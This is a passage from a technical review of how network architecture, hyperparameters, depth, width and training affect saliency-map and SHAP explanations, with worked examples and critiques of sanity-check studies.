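| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The object stays visible, but the signs of the scores change |
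| Guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes |

Whether gradient times input and integrated gradients passed the test depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The rank correlation stayed high when they used absolute scores, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The test with shuffled labels gave similar results. Gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, while guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a digit. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail these tests can't help with debugging a model or any other task that depends on what the model learned.

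The same group proposed a cause in an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). They conjectured that explanations mostly reflect low-level features such as edges, and that the architecture acts as a strong prior on those features, meaning that the arrangement of the layers largely determines which simple patterns a network responds to, even before training. They cited earlier work that used the features of an untrained convolutional network to classify MNIST digits with an error of about 2%.

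*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* includes an example simple enough to calculate by hand. The network applies one small filter at every position of an image, passes each result through a ReLU and adds up the results. A one-dimensional version can use the filter (−2, 1, 2), which might have been drawn at random. Each unit then computes −2 times the pixel to its left, plus its own pixel, plus 2 times the pixel to its right. The table shows a row of pixels whose brightness drops from 3 to 1 in the middle and stays constant beyond both ends.

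| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input to the ReLU | 3 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of the output | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

In the uniform areas every ReLU is on, and the gradient is the sum of the filter's weights, −2 + 1 + 2 = 1. At the edge two ReLUs switch off, which changes the gradient of the four nearest pixels. A different filter would change these values, but the gradient would still be the same at every pixel of a uniform area, so only the edges could stand out. The gradient of a linear model with random weights is just those weights, so its map is white noise. Neither model has learned anything, so the edges in the first map come from the convolution and the image together. This comparison isolates the effect of architecture better than the larger experiments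 do, because those compare networks with the same architecture.

### The dispute over the tests

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to the workshop paper in *A Note about*. They attributed the apparent stability of integrated gradients to two choices in that paper's analysis, ignoring the signs of the scores and counting pixels whose score is zero by definition. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores exactly zero for any network, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black.

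Shared zeros can produce a high rank correlation on their own. If a fraction p of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the expected Spearman correlation in a large image is

ρ = 3p / (3p + (1 − p)²).

This gives 0.86 when p is 0.5 and 0.98 when p is 0.8. Sundararajan and Taly found that the correlation between trained and randomised networks dropped from nearly 1 to about 0.4 when they left out the black pixels, and to 0 when they used all the pixels but kept the signs. They explained the 0.4 that remained without the black pixels by the fact that integrated gradients multiply by the input. An image multiplied by two different random vectors gives two maps whose absolute scores correlate at 0.42, so that part of the similarity comes from the image, not the architecture.

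In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that multiplying by the input carries the input's structure into the map. They repeated the tests on text and concluded that the image results don't transfer directly.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raise a different objection, which concerns the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should rely on the digit, and an untrained one may respond to it because nothing else is there. Similar maps would then be correct for both networks and would not be evidence against the method. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use for the test.

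Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which trained and untrained networks should respond to different things. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they placed two ImageNet objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these tests. Its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one. The evidence is mainly example images, but a few clear examples are enough to show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. These examples don't help a user with an ordinary photograph of one centred object, where the map might look the same if the network had learned nothing.

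In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) questioned the use of randomisation tests to rank explanation methods. Pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps have almost no structural similarity whether or not the network has been randomised. Raw gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them pass. Binder and colleagues also tested methods by blurring the highest-scoring patches of an image and recording how the prediction changed. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation does worse than all three under randomisation. They acknowledge that the blurring test is also flawed, because it creates images unlike those the network was trained on.

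They also showed that a faithful map should sometimes survive randomisation of the upper layers:

- If the lower layers ignore part of an image, it stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do.
- In a ResNet, shortcuts carry signals around the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so the explanations should have stayed similar too.
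- Strong signals tend to stay influential under random weights. Take two equally large groups of units, with every value in the first at least ten times every value in the second. When the first group's total contribution to a unit in the next layer is positive, the second group's contribution exceeds it with a probability of at most about 3%.

All three effects depend on lower layers that still have their trained weights. A map that survives partial randomisation may therefore reflect what those layers learned, and only randomising the whole network rules this out. For example, *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from the SplitLRP method hardly changed (Spearman correlation of about 1.00) when the researchers randomised the last three layers of a VGG16 network. This shows that the maps don't depend on the last three layers' weights, but not whether they come from the architecture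 or from what the earlier layers learned.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomisation test only to check whether the weights affect the map at all. Sarpong and Commey likewise call it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative.

Two tests from 2026 did randomise whole networks. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports that maps from one form of αβ-LRP on a vision transformer had a Spearman correlation of 0.45 before and after randomisation, the highest of all the methods tested. For ε-LRP on VGG-16, the correlation was 0.34. The paper also treats each explanation as a probability distribution over paths from the output back through the network, and measures how far randomisation shifts that distribution. By this measure, the backward calculation changed about as much as it could, so different paths through the network can evidently produce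 partly similar maps.

The second test shows how much the result depends on the measure of similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer that produces its own explanation map. After full randomisation, the new map was very close to the old one by cosine similarity (0.963), but the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give, and the patch rankings were negatively correlated. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps that are positive and fairly even. For example, two unrelated maps whose values average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.96.

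*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal version of the test that uses explanations of many randomised networks with the same architecture as a null distribution. Researchers would accept a finding about the trained network only if it stood out from that distribution. The problem also affects methods that study a network's internal features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that several common quality scores for such features didn't always separate trained language models from random ones.

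### Hyperparameters as treatments

Only trained networks are deployed, so the more practical question is how design choices affect their explanations. Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, studied this with methods from causal inference. They treated each hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training, like a treatment in a medical trial. For example, if two networks are trained with different optimisers and given the same image, any difference between their predictions is the optimiser's effect on the prediction, and any difference between their explanations is its effect on the explanation. They reasoned that if explanations reflect predictions, the two effects should be closely related.

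Training thousands of networks is expensive, so they used an existing collection. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, had trained about 30,000 small convolutional networks on each of four datasets: MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (house numbers), with the last two converted to greyscale. Every network had three convolutional layers with 16 filters each and a total of 4,970 weights and biases. The following hyperparameters varied:

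- the activation function
- the optimiser and its learning rate
- the method for drawing the initial weights, their spread, and the method for setting the initial biases
- the strength of dropout and of the penalty on large weights
- the fraction of the training data used.

Unterthiner and colleagues drew these settings independently at random, which makes it easier to identify the causal effect of each one. Engineers who choose settings by hand tend to combine them in ways that work well, so their effects are hard to separate.

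Karimi and colleagues explained the networks' predictions with gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. They capped extreme scores, rescaled each map and set negative scores to zero so that all four methods were comparable. A prediction is a list of class probabilities and an explanation is an image, so they needed a measure of difference that works for both. They used the squared kernel distance

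D²(a, b) = k(a, a) − 2k(a, b) + k(b, b), with k(a, b) = exp(−γ‖a − b‖²).

Since k(a, a) is always 1, this simplifies to 2 − 2exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), which is 0 for identical predictions or maps and approaches 2 for very different ones. Three other kernels gave similar results. To estimate the effect of one hyperparameter value, such as one optimiser, they averaged its distance from the alternatives over the other settings.

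Their reference was an artificial explanation called Identity, which repeats the prediction. Its two effects are always equal, so their correlation is 1. They then compared networks only within groups of similar accuracy. The table gives each group's range of test accuracy in per cent.

| Percentile of networks by accuracy | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | MNIST | Fashion MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 5–15 | 7–17 | 4–11 | 1–11 |
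| 20–40 | 15–25 | 17–19.5 | 11–35 | 11–47 |
| 40–60 | 25–33 | 19.5–19.6 | 35–73 | 47–68 |
| 60–80 | 33–38 | 19.6–33 | 73–89 | 68–76 |
| 80–90 | 38–46 | 33–51 | 89–95 | 76–82 |
| 90–95 | 46–50 | 51–59 | 95–96 | 82–84 |
| 95–99 | 50–52 | 59–65 | 96–97 | 84–85 |
| 99–100 | 50–57 | 65–78 | 97–98 | 85–88 |

Many networks in the lower groups had learned almost nothing. The largest class in SVHN makes up about 19% of the images, and many of the SVHN networks seem to have predicted that class for every image.

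All the types of hyperparameter, including the activation function, had effects of similar size. The correlation between their effects on predictions and on explanations varied with model accuracy. For gradients and integrated gradients, it was higher in the more accurate groups of models but fell in the top 1%. The highest correlations were only around 0.5, compared with 1 for Identity.

Karimi and colleagues then tried to separate two ways a hyperparameter could affect an explanation. It could change the prediction, which in turn changes the explanation (the mediated effect), or it could change the explanation without going through the prediction (the direct effect). To estimate the direct effect, they randomly exchanged predictions among the networks, recomputed each network's explanation for the prediction it had received, and calculated the correlation again. They used the drop in correlation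 to estimate the mediated effect.

If explanations mainly reflected predictions, the drop would be large. It was smaller than Identity's for every method, and the gap widened as the networks became more accurate. With SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence appeared to be direct, even though Grad-CAM had passed the randomisation tests. Karimi and colleagues concluded that the better a model performs, the more its explanation depends on something other than the prediction. They found this especially worrying because people are more likely to deploy accurate models.

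### What the direct effect includes

A direct effect can arise even when the explanations are correct, because a prediction contains much less information than the function that produced it. The functions f = 2x₁ and g = x₁ + x₂ both equal 2 at the point (1, 1), but their gradients are (2, 0) and (1, 1), and both gradients are correct. If one hyperparameter setting led to f and another to g, the prediction wouldn't change, so the whole effect on the explanation would count as direct. An explanation that behaved like Identity would have to be the same for f and g at this point, so a user couldn't learn from it which inputs the model relies on.

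For three of the four methods, all of the direct effect must be of this kind. Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients are implementation invariant, so for a given image and class a hyperparameter can change their scores only by changing the network's function. The hyperparameters can affect SmoothGrad only through the trained model, although Karimi and colleagues write that the influence comes mostly from the hyperparameters and not from the trained model. Grad-CAM could also respond to changes in implementation that leave the function the same. Hyperparameters leave clear traces in the weights. *Model Zoos* (2022) reports that, when the seed was fixed, simple linear models could identify a network's activation function and initialisation method from its weights with very high accuracy. How much such traces contribute to the Grad-CAM result is unknown.

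The widening gap may also have a statistical cause. Karimi and colleagues observed that predictions vary less among accurate networks, while explanations vary about as much. If the effect on the explanation equals the effect on the prediction plus unrelated variation with the same standard deviation, the two effects correlate at 1/√2, or 0.71. If the standard deviation of the effect on the prediction then falls to a quarter of that, and the unrelated variation stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.25/√(0.25² + 1), or 0.24, even though the link between prediction and explanation hasn't changed. Identity avoids this problem because it has no unrelated variation.

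Exchanging the predictions may add to the gap. A saliency method uses the prediction only to select which class to explain, and accurate networks usually predict the same class. Two MNIST networks that are each at least 97% accurate must agree on at least 94% of the images. If Karimi and colleagues exchanged predictions within such a group, at least 94% of the saliency maps would on average have stayed the same, leaving little room for the correlation to drop. Identity copies the full list of probabilities, however, so its explanation changes with every exchange. Karimi and colleagues describe the procedure as only an approximation to mediation analysis, whose standard methods are hard to apply to images and nonlinear relationships.

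Rescaling the maps removed another connection to the prediction, because integrated gradients scores no longer add up to the change in the network's output from the baseline (completeness). If one network's output rises by 0.6 and another's by 0.9, and their scores are in the same proportions, the second network's scores are all 1.5 times as large, but the two maps are identical after rescaling.

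The measured effects may also include variation unrelated to the hyperparameter being studied. Such variation tends to cancel out in an average of ordinary differences, but it accumulates in squared distances because they are never negative. The measured effect of an optimiser is therefore too large unless the compared networks match in every other way, and close matches are rare among settings drawn at random. This shared source of variation might explain why all the hyperparameters seemed to have similar effects.

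The random seed could account for some of this variation. Karimi and colleagues state that the seed was the same throughout, but Unterthiner and colleagues write that they used "one random seed per hyperparameter configuration", which could mean a different seed for each network. If so, the hyperparameter effects would include the differences between seeds described in the previous section.

The study provides good evidence that the change in a prediction is a poor guide to the change in its explanation. Whether the results apply to larger networks is uncertain. The best CIFAR-10 networks in the collection reached only 57% accuracy, so even the top group contains models that few people would deploy. The study also provides little evidence about architecture, because all the networks had the same depth and width, and the activation function was the only architectural choice that varied.

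## How do the number of layers and the units per layer affect explanations?

Extra layers and units don't have to change an explanation. If a hidden unit in a trained ReLU network has an outgoing weight of 6, replacing it with two copies that each have an outgoing weight of 3 makes the network wider but doesn't change the function it computes. Inserting a layer that copies the values after a ReLU makes the network deeper and also keeps the function the same, because ReLU leaves non-negative numbers as they are. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values stay the same, and in these two cases so do the scores from the basic LRP rule. Depth and width therefore affect explanations mainly because training with more layers and units leads to a different function, which may bend more sharply or combine more inputs at once.

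### A limit on how fast the gradient can change

Suppose the explanation is the gradient, and we want to know how much it can change when the input moves a short distance. The network has L hidden layers with the softplus activation φ(z) = ln(1 + e^(bz))/b, a smooth version of ReLU in which b sets how sharply the curve bends. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units, with a weight vector of length 1. The weight matrix of each hidden layer has spectral norm s, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector.

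The slope of softplus lies between 0 and 1, so the activations never amplify a change. Moving the input by a small distance δ therefore moves the values that enter the activations of layer l by at most s^l · δ. The slope changes at a rate of at most b/4, so each slope in layer l changes by at most (b/4) · s^l · δ. The chain rule multiplies this change by the weights above layer l, which contribute at most s^(L−l), and by the weights from layer l down to the input, which contribute at most s^l. Adding up the layers gives

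change in the gradient ≤ (b/4) · [s^(L+1) + s^(L+2) + … + s^(2L)] · δ.

The table gives this limit per unit of input change for b = 1.

| Spectral norm s | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.1 | 15.4 | 473 |

The effect of depth on the limit depends on the weight norms. When each layer can stretch its input by a factor of up to 1.5 (s = 1.5), going from two layers to four raises the limit sevenfold. Part of this increase only reflects larger gradients, whose maximum possible length rises from 2.25 to 5.06, and rescaling the saliency map would remove that part. When each layer shrinks its input, a deep network can have a lower limit than a shallow one.

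Width doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect the limit only through s. Initial weights are commonly drawn with a variance of 2 divided by the number of units, which gives a large square weight matrix a spectral norm of about 2.8 whatever its width. Wide and narrow networks therefore start with about the same limit, and any difference between them develops in training.

The limit is an upper bound, and a network's gradient can change much more slowly than the bound allows. In a chain with one softplus unit per layer, weights of 1 and no biases, one layer computes ln(1 + e^x), two layers compute ln(2 + e^x), and L layers compute ln(L + e^x). The gradient never changes faster than 1/4 per unit of x at any depth, although the bound rises to 1.0 at four layers.

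The same chain is a counterexample to a published bound. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines the max-sensitivity of an explanation as its largest change when the input moves by at most r. For the gradient of a softplus network, Proposition A.1 of the paper bounds max-sensitivity by r times the product of ‖Wᵢ‖²/4 over all the layers, which is r/16 for the two-layer chain. But the gradient is 0.5 at x = ln 2 and 0.525 at x = ln 2 + 0.1, and this change of 0.025 is four times the bound for r = 0.1.

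The proposition is correct for one layer. It fails for more because it multiplies the layers' curvature limits, whereas the product rule adds a term for each layer. The error matters for depth because, with weight norms of 1, the printed formula would make explanations four times as stable with every added layer. Yeh and colleagues use the result to suggest penalising large weights to make gradient explanations less sensitive. The corrected bound supports that advice because it also falls as the norms fall. No finite bound of this kind exists for ReLU, which softplus approaches as b goes to infinity, because ReLU's gradient jumps.

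Measurements on trained networks also suggest that such quantities limit instability but don't predict it. *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning* (2026) compared spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a network stretches different directions, with how much the gradient changed under small input shifts. On MNIST digits, the spectral entropies clustered near 3.3, and gradient instability was usually between 0.001 and 0.01. Within that range, the two were only weakly correlated, and the correlation varied with the random seed, so spectral entropy was a poor guide to which digits had unstable explanations.

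### Shattered gradients

A bound describes the worst case, but *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied the average behaviour of networks with random weights. It computed the gradients of ReLU networks with a single input and 200 units per layer at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring points had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one point was almost useless for predicting the gradient at the next.

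The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over paths from the input to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is active, and nothing otherwise. With random weights, different paths make uncorrelated contributions, so the correlation between the gradients at two inputs is the share of active paths they have in common. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half of the units in a layer and that a quarter are active for both inputs. A unit that is active for the first input is then active for the second with probability 1/2, and a whole path of L layers is shared with probability 1/2^L.

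Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this down. At each layer the variance of the gradient doubles, because one part comes through the skip and one through the weights. The covariance between the gradients at two inputs grows by a factor of 1 + 1/2, because both inputs always share the skip. The correlation is therefore (3/4)^L, which still falls exponentially. Adding batch normalisation and multiplying each layer's contribution by a factor β makes the correlation fall much more slowly, roughly as 1/(β√L). The last column below uses β = 1.

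| Layers | Plain network | Skip connections only | Skip connections and batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 50 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | below 10⁻⁶ | 0.14 |

Lowering β raises the correlation further. For a 100-layer network, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a typical correlation of 0.1 at β = 1 and 0.7 at β = 0.1.

These correlations apply to two inputs that activate units almost independently, like two unrelated images. Pairs of similar inputs, such as a photograph and a slightly noisy copy, are more relevant for explanations. If, in every layer, a fraction q of the units active for one input are also active for the other, the same argument gives a gradient correlation of q^L. With q = 0.99, the gradients correlate at 0.95 after five layers and 0.61 after fifty. With q = 0.9, the correlations are 0.59 and 0.005. In a deep plain network,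 the noisy copy could therefore get a completely different gradient map from the original photograph.

The analysis covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. They mainly wanted to understand why very deep networks are hard to train. Shattering also depends on more than depth. In a plain 50-layer network without batch normalisation, most units in the last layer were either always on or always off. An always-on unit is linear, so the assumption about shared units fails in that network.

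Shattering is one plausible cause of the speckle in gradient maps of deep networks. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2019) proposes instead that the noise appears when irrelevant features pass through ReLUs, and reduces it by cutting off low values at each layer on the backward pass. Irrelevant features could pass through ReLUs in a network of any depth.

Down-sampling is a third factor that makes it risky to compare standard networks of different depth. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) took saliency maps from individual layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The maps got worse each time the layer size changed in ResNet-50, but not in VGG-16. The paper attributes this to ResNet-50's down-sampling, which skips positions without pooling neighbouring values and so leaves fine-grained artefacts. ResNet-50 is also deeper than VGG-16 and has skip connections,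 so someone who compared only the two sets of maps could easily attribute the effect of down-sampling to depth or skip connections.

### Interactions between inputs

An attribution gives each input one score, which works best when the inputs act separately. Mean dimension measures how far a function departs from that. Suppose the inputs are independent. We can split the function into parts that depend on one input, parts that depend on a pair, parts that depend on three, and so on, so that the variance of the output is the sum of the variances of the parts. If u is a group of |u| inputs and its part has variance σᵤ², the mean dimension is

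D = Σᵤ |u| · σᵤ² / σ²,

where σ² is the total variance. It is the average size of the groups, weighted by their share of the variance. For two inputs with mean 0 and variance 1, x₁ + x₂ has a mean dimension of 1 and x₁x₂ has a mean dimension of 2. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ has three parts of equal variance, so its mean dimension is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or 1.33.

Calculating every part is infeasible for an image. A simpler method replaces input i with its value from another randomly chosen example, records the squared change in the output, and takes half the average. Adding the results for all inputs and dividing by σ² gives D.

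Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022), in *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, first tested this on the Ishigami function,

g = sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁,

with inputs spread evenly between −π and π. About 31% of its variance comes from x₁ alone, 44% from x₂ alone and 24% from x₁ and x₃ together, so the mean dimension is 1.24. A ReLU network with hidden layers of 300 and 50 units gave an average estimate of 1.241 over 20 repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.0066. Replacing ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, or adding seven irrelevant inputs made little difference. When a network learns a simple function accurately, its interactions come from the data, and the activation function hardly matters.

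The activation function does matter inside the network. Hahn and colleagues treated every unit as an output and averaged the mean dimensions in each layer. In the first layer of the Ishigami network, the average was about 1.01 before the ReLU and 1.19 after it. ReLU added more interaction in the first layer, and tanh added more in the second. With tanh, the second layer's average was higher than the final output's mean dimension, so the last layer must have cancelled some interactions. In untrained networks with 200 random inputs, the output had a mean dimension of 1.86 with ReLU and 1.05 with tanh.

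They repeated the analysis on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The inputs are principal components of the pixels, which an added layer turns back into pixels before passing them to the trained network. The final output is the negative log-probability of the correct class.

| Stage of LeNet-5 | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Activation | 1.24 | 1.18 |
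| Max pooling | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| Second convolution | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| Activation | 1.73 | 1.72 |
| Max pooling | 3.22 | 2.09 |
| Linear layer | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Activation | 2.34 | 1.40 |
| Linear layer | 0.89 | 1.15 |
| Final output | 2.69 | 3.18 |

ReLU raised the mean dimension more than tanh did at all three activations, yet the tanh network ended up with the higher value. The second max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small area, had nearly as large an effect on the ReLU network as the ReLU step with the largest effect. Several values are below 1, which is impossible for independent inputs because every group contains at least one input. Principal components are uncorrelated but can be dependent, so for images the mean dimension is better treated as an index for comparing networks than as a literal average group size.

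Hahn and colleagues then compared architectures, all trained on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs.

| Network | Mean dimension | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.55 |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.58 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.14 | 22.43 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.29 | 21.47 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.65 | 20.98 |
| ResNet-101 | 8.06 | 21.19 |
| ResNet-152 | 7.80 | 22.20 |

They conclude that mean dimension rises with the complexity of the network and, within one architecture, with the number of layers, up to about 50 layers. The most useful comparison is between ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, which have almost equal test errors but mean dimensions of 6.14 and 7.80. This suggests that a larger network can rely more on interactions without being more accurate.

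The evidence that depth raises the mean dimension is weaker. DenseNet-121 has 121 layers but a lower mean dimension than ResNet-18. Within the ResNets, most of the increase comes between 34 and 50 layers, where the design also switches from blocks of two convolutions to blocks of three with more channels. Going from 18 to 34 layers adds 0.15, as does going from 50 to 152. Differences that small may be noise, since the paper also reports a second result for ResNet-101, with a mean dimension of 7.91 and a test error of 19.18%.

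Interactions make attributions harder to read because a single score includes a share of every joint effect. At the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the functions x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ and 1.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ both equal 3, and both give each input a Shapley value of 1.5. Setting x₂ to zero lowers the first function by 2 and the second by 1.5, so the score matches the effect of removing the input only for the second function. The gap grows with the size of the interaction. In a product of eight inputs that all equal 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/8, but removing any one of them takes the output from 1 to 0.

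Methods also agree less when inputs interact. If a function is a sum of functions of one input each, integrated gradients and Shapley values give identical scores when they use the same baseline. But for x₁x₂² at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients give (1/3, 2/3) and Shapley values give (1/2, 1/2). Because the score of x₁ depends on x₂, the explanation of one case is also a poor guide to the explanation of a similar case. The explanations of a deeper network that uses larger interactions could therefore vary more between methods and between cases, even if every score is correct. Hahn and colleagues did not test this.

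They compared maps of pixel importance, averaged over the whole dataset, for LeNet-5, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101. All three networks relied mostly on the centre of the image, where the objects usually are. The unimportant border was considerably wider for LeNet-5, so they suggest that the larger networks may take more of the image into account.

### Layer size and SHAP rankings

Biologists often use attributions to choose molecules for further study, so the ranking matters more than the scores. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (Claborne, Flores and colleagues, 2025) tests how layer size affects such rankings. The main dataset contained measurements of 4,896 proteins and 138 metabolites (small molecules produced by the cell's chemistry) from 60 samples of human lung cells, some infected with influenza. One network processed the metabolites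 and another the proteins, and further layers combined the two results to predict whether the cells were infected.

The researchers added between 100 and 4,000 columns of random noise to the metabolite data and retrained the networks ten times at each level. They then compared the SHAP rankings of the real molecules with and without the noise, using a version of Kendall's correlation that gives more weight to the top ranks. They tested two schemes, one with fixed layer sizes and one in which the metabolite network grew and the protein network shrank as they added noise.

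The better scheme depended on the size of the protein network. Resizing kept the rankings more stable when the network's layers started with 128 units, but the fixed sizes did so when they started with 512. Generalizing from either starting size alone would have given the wrong result for the other.

Claborne and colleagues speculate that a smaller network is less able to exploit the noise, which would make its rankings more consistent. Their comparison of the two fixed schemes suggests the opposite, because the rankings degraded less with 512 units than with 128. With 128 units, the resized networks also became less accurate as the noise increased, while the fixed ones remained near-perfect. The protein network may have become too small to learn the task, in which case its stable rankings describe a worse model. The experiment therefore shows that layer size can change SHAP rankings, but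 not that it does so when accuracy is equal.

The training run also had a large effect. Molecules with some of the best average ranks fell to the middle of the list in some runs, and others that usually ranked near the bottom occasionally came near the top. Claborne and colleagues recommend training the network several times and looking at the spread of each molecule's rank. They used DeepSHAP, so some of the spread may come from differences in implementation, as in the Bank of England study.

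*Impacts of Model Choice in XAI* (Alexander, 2023), a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, examines whether the number and type of layers affect SHAP. Alexander argues that they shouldn't, and that only the quality of the prediction should matter. He trained 400 convolutional networks, 400 LSTMs and 400 transformers to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and kept the 40 most accurate of each type. People had highlighted the phrases in the reviews that justified each review's label.

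Every model had a first module that selected words from the review and a second that classified the review from those words. Two penalties in training encouraged the first module to select few words and to select words that were close together. Alexander then retrained each model with the penalties set to zero and compared the SHAP explanations of both versions of each model with the human highlights. The F1 score combines the share of the words SHAP chose that people had highlighted with the share of highlighted words that SHAP chose.

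| Model type | Accuracy with penalties | Accuracy without | F1 with penalties | F1 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.131 | 0.140 |
| LSTM | 0.718 | 0.718 | 0.176 | 0.173 |

Only the convolutional networks had a statistically significant difference in F1 (p = 0.011), and their accuracy didn't differ significantly (p = 0.67). The transformers' scores of 0.143 and 0.148 are swapped between two tables in the thesis, but the difference wasn't significant either way. Alexander concludes that a model's structure influences SHAP.

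Alexander's thesis doesn't test the number or type of layers, because the two models in each pair had the same layers and differed only in their training penalties. His SHAP scores depend only on the models' inputs and outputs, so the penalties probably changed the function the models compute. Alexander suggests something similar. The word-selecting module saw only complete reviews in training, so it may behave oddly on the partly masked reviews that SHAP feeds it. Equal accuracy doesn't rule this out, because accuracy is measured on complete reviews.

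In his search, Alexander tried transformers with 2, 4 or 8 layers, convolutional networks with 4 to 128 filters, and LSTMs with 20 to 200 units. But he left these measures of size out of the regressions he used to explain the F1 scores. He did include the type of word vectors, which had a clear effect. Fixed, pre-trained vectors lowered the accuracy of the convolutional networks by about 5 percentage points but raised their F1 score by 0.026. Less accurate models can therefore have explanations that look more like human ones, which makes F1 a poor test of whether SHAP is faithful to the model.

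### Controlled sweeps of depth and width

The cleanest way to study size is to vary it within one design. Butkus, Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, varied the size of a convolutional network with up to six layers and 48 channels per layer. They penalized the use of later layers and of many channels, and trained networks on CIFAR-10 at six levels of each penalty, with several random starts. A high depth penalty produced shallow, wide networks, and a high breadth penalty produced deep, narrow ones. Some of these networks were about equally accurate.

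Butkus and colleagues explained the networks by perturbing parts of the image and measured the entropy of each explanation map, which is higher when importance is spread more evenly. Networks under strong depth pressure relied on features across the whole image, while less constrained ones focused on parts such as a dog's face. Strong breadth pressure also spread the maps out. Both pressures lowered accuracy, so the spread might come from poorer predictions. Among networks of matched accuracy, the shallower ones had only slightly higher entropy. Butkus and colleagues leave a more controlled test to future work.

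This trend does not necessarily contradict the wider border that Hahn and colleagues found for the shallow LeNet-5, because the two results measure different things. A network could focus on one small part of each image and still use most of the frame across a dataset, because the location of that part varies. The penalties in the 2026 experiment also work by shrinking weights, especially in later layers, so a network under depth pressure differs from the others in its weight norms as well as its depth. The bound on the gradient shows that these norms can affect an explanation even when the number of layers stays the same.

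*The Price of Robustness* (2026) tested the effect of width in fully connected networks with four or eight layers and 128 to 2,048 units per layer. It measured the stability of the predicted class, not of explanations. Stability generally rose with width, but in some eight-layer networks it fell at first. The paper attributes the drop to differences in training time, because training continues to push examples away from the boundary between classes even after the network classifies them correctly. When all the networks trained for equally long, stability rose across the full range of widths. Mean dimension also grew during training in the experiments of Hahn and colleagues, so a study that compares explanations after different amounts of training could mistake an effect of training time for an effect of size.

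None of these experiments fully separates the effect of size on explanations from the effect of accuracy. The matched comparison by Butkus and colleagues comes closest for depth, which had a small effect. For width, the best comparison is the Bank of England study of credit default, in which changing the hidden layer size affected explanations about as much as changing the random seed.

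## How does the activation function affect explanations?

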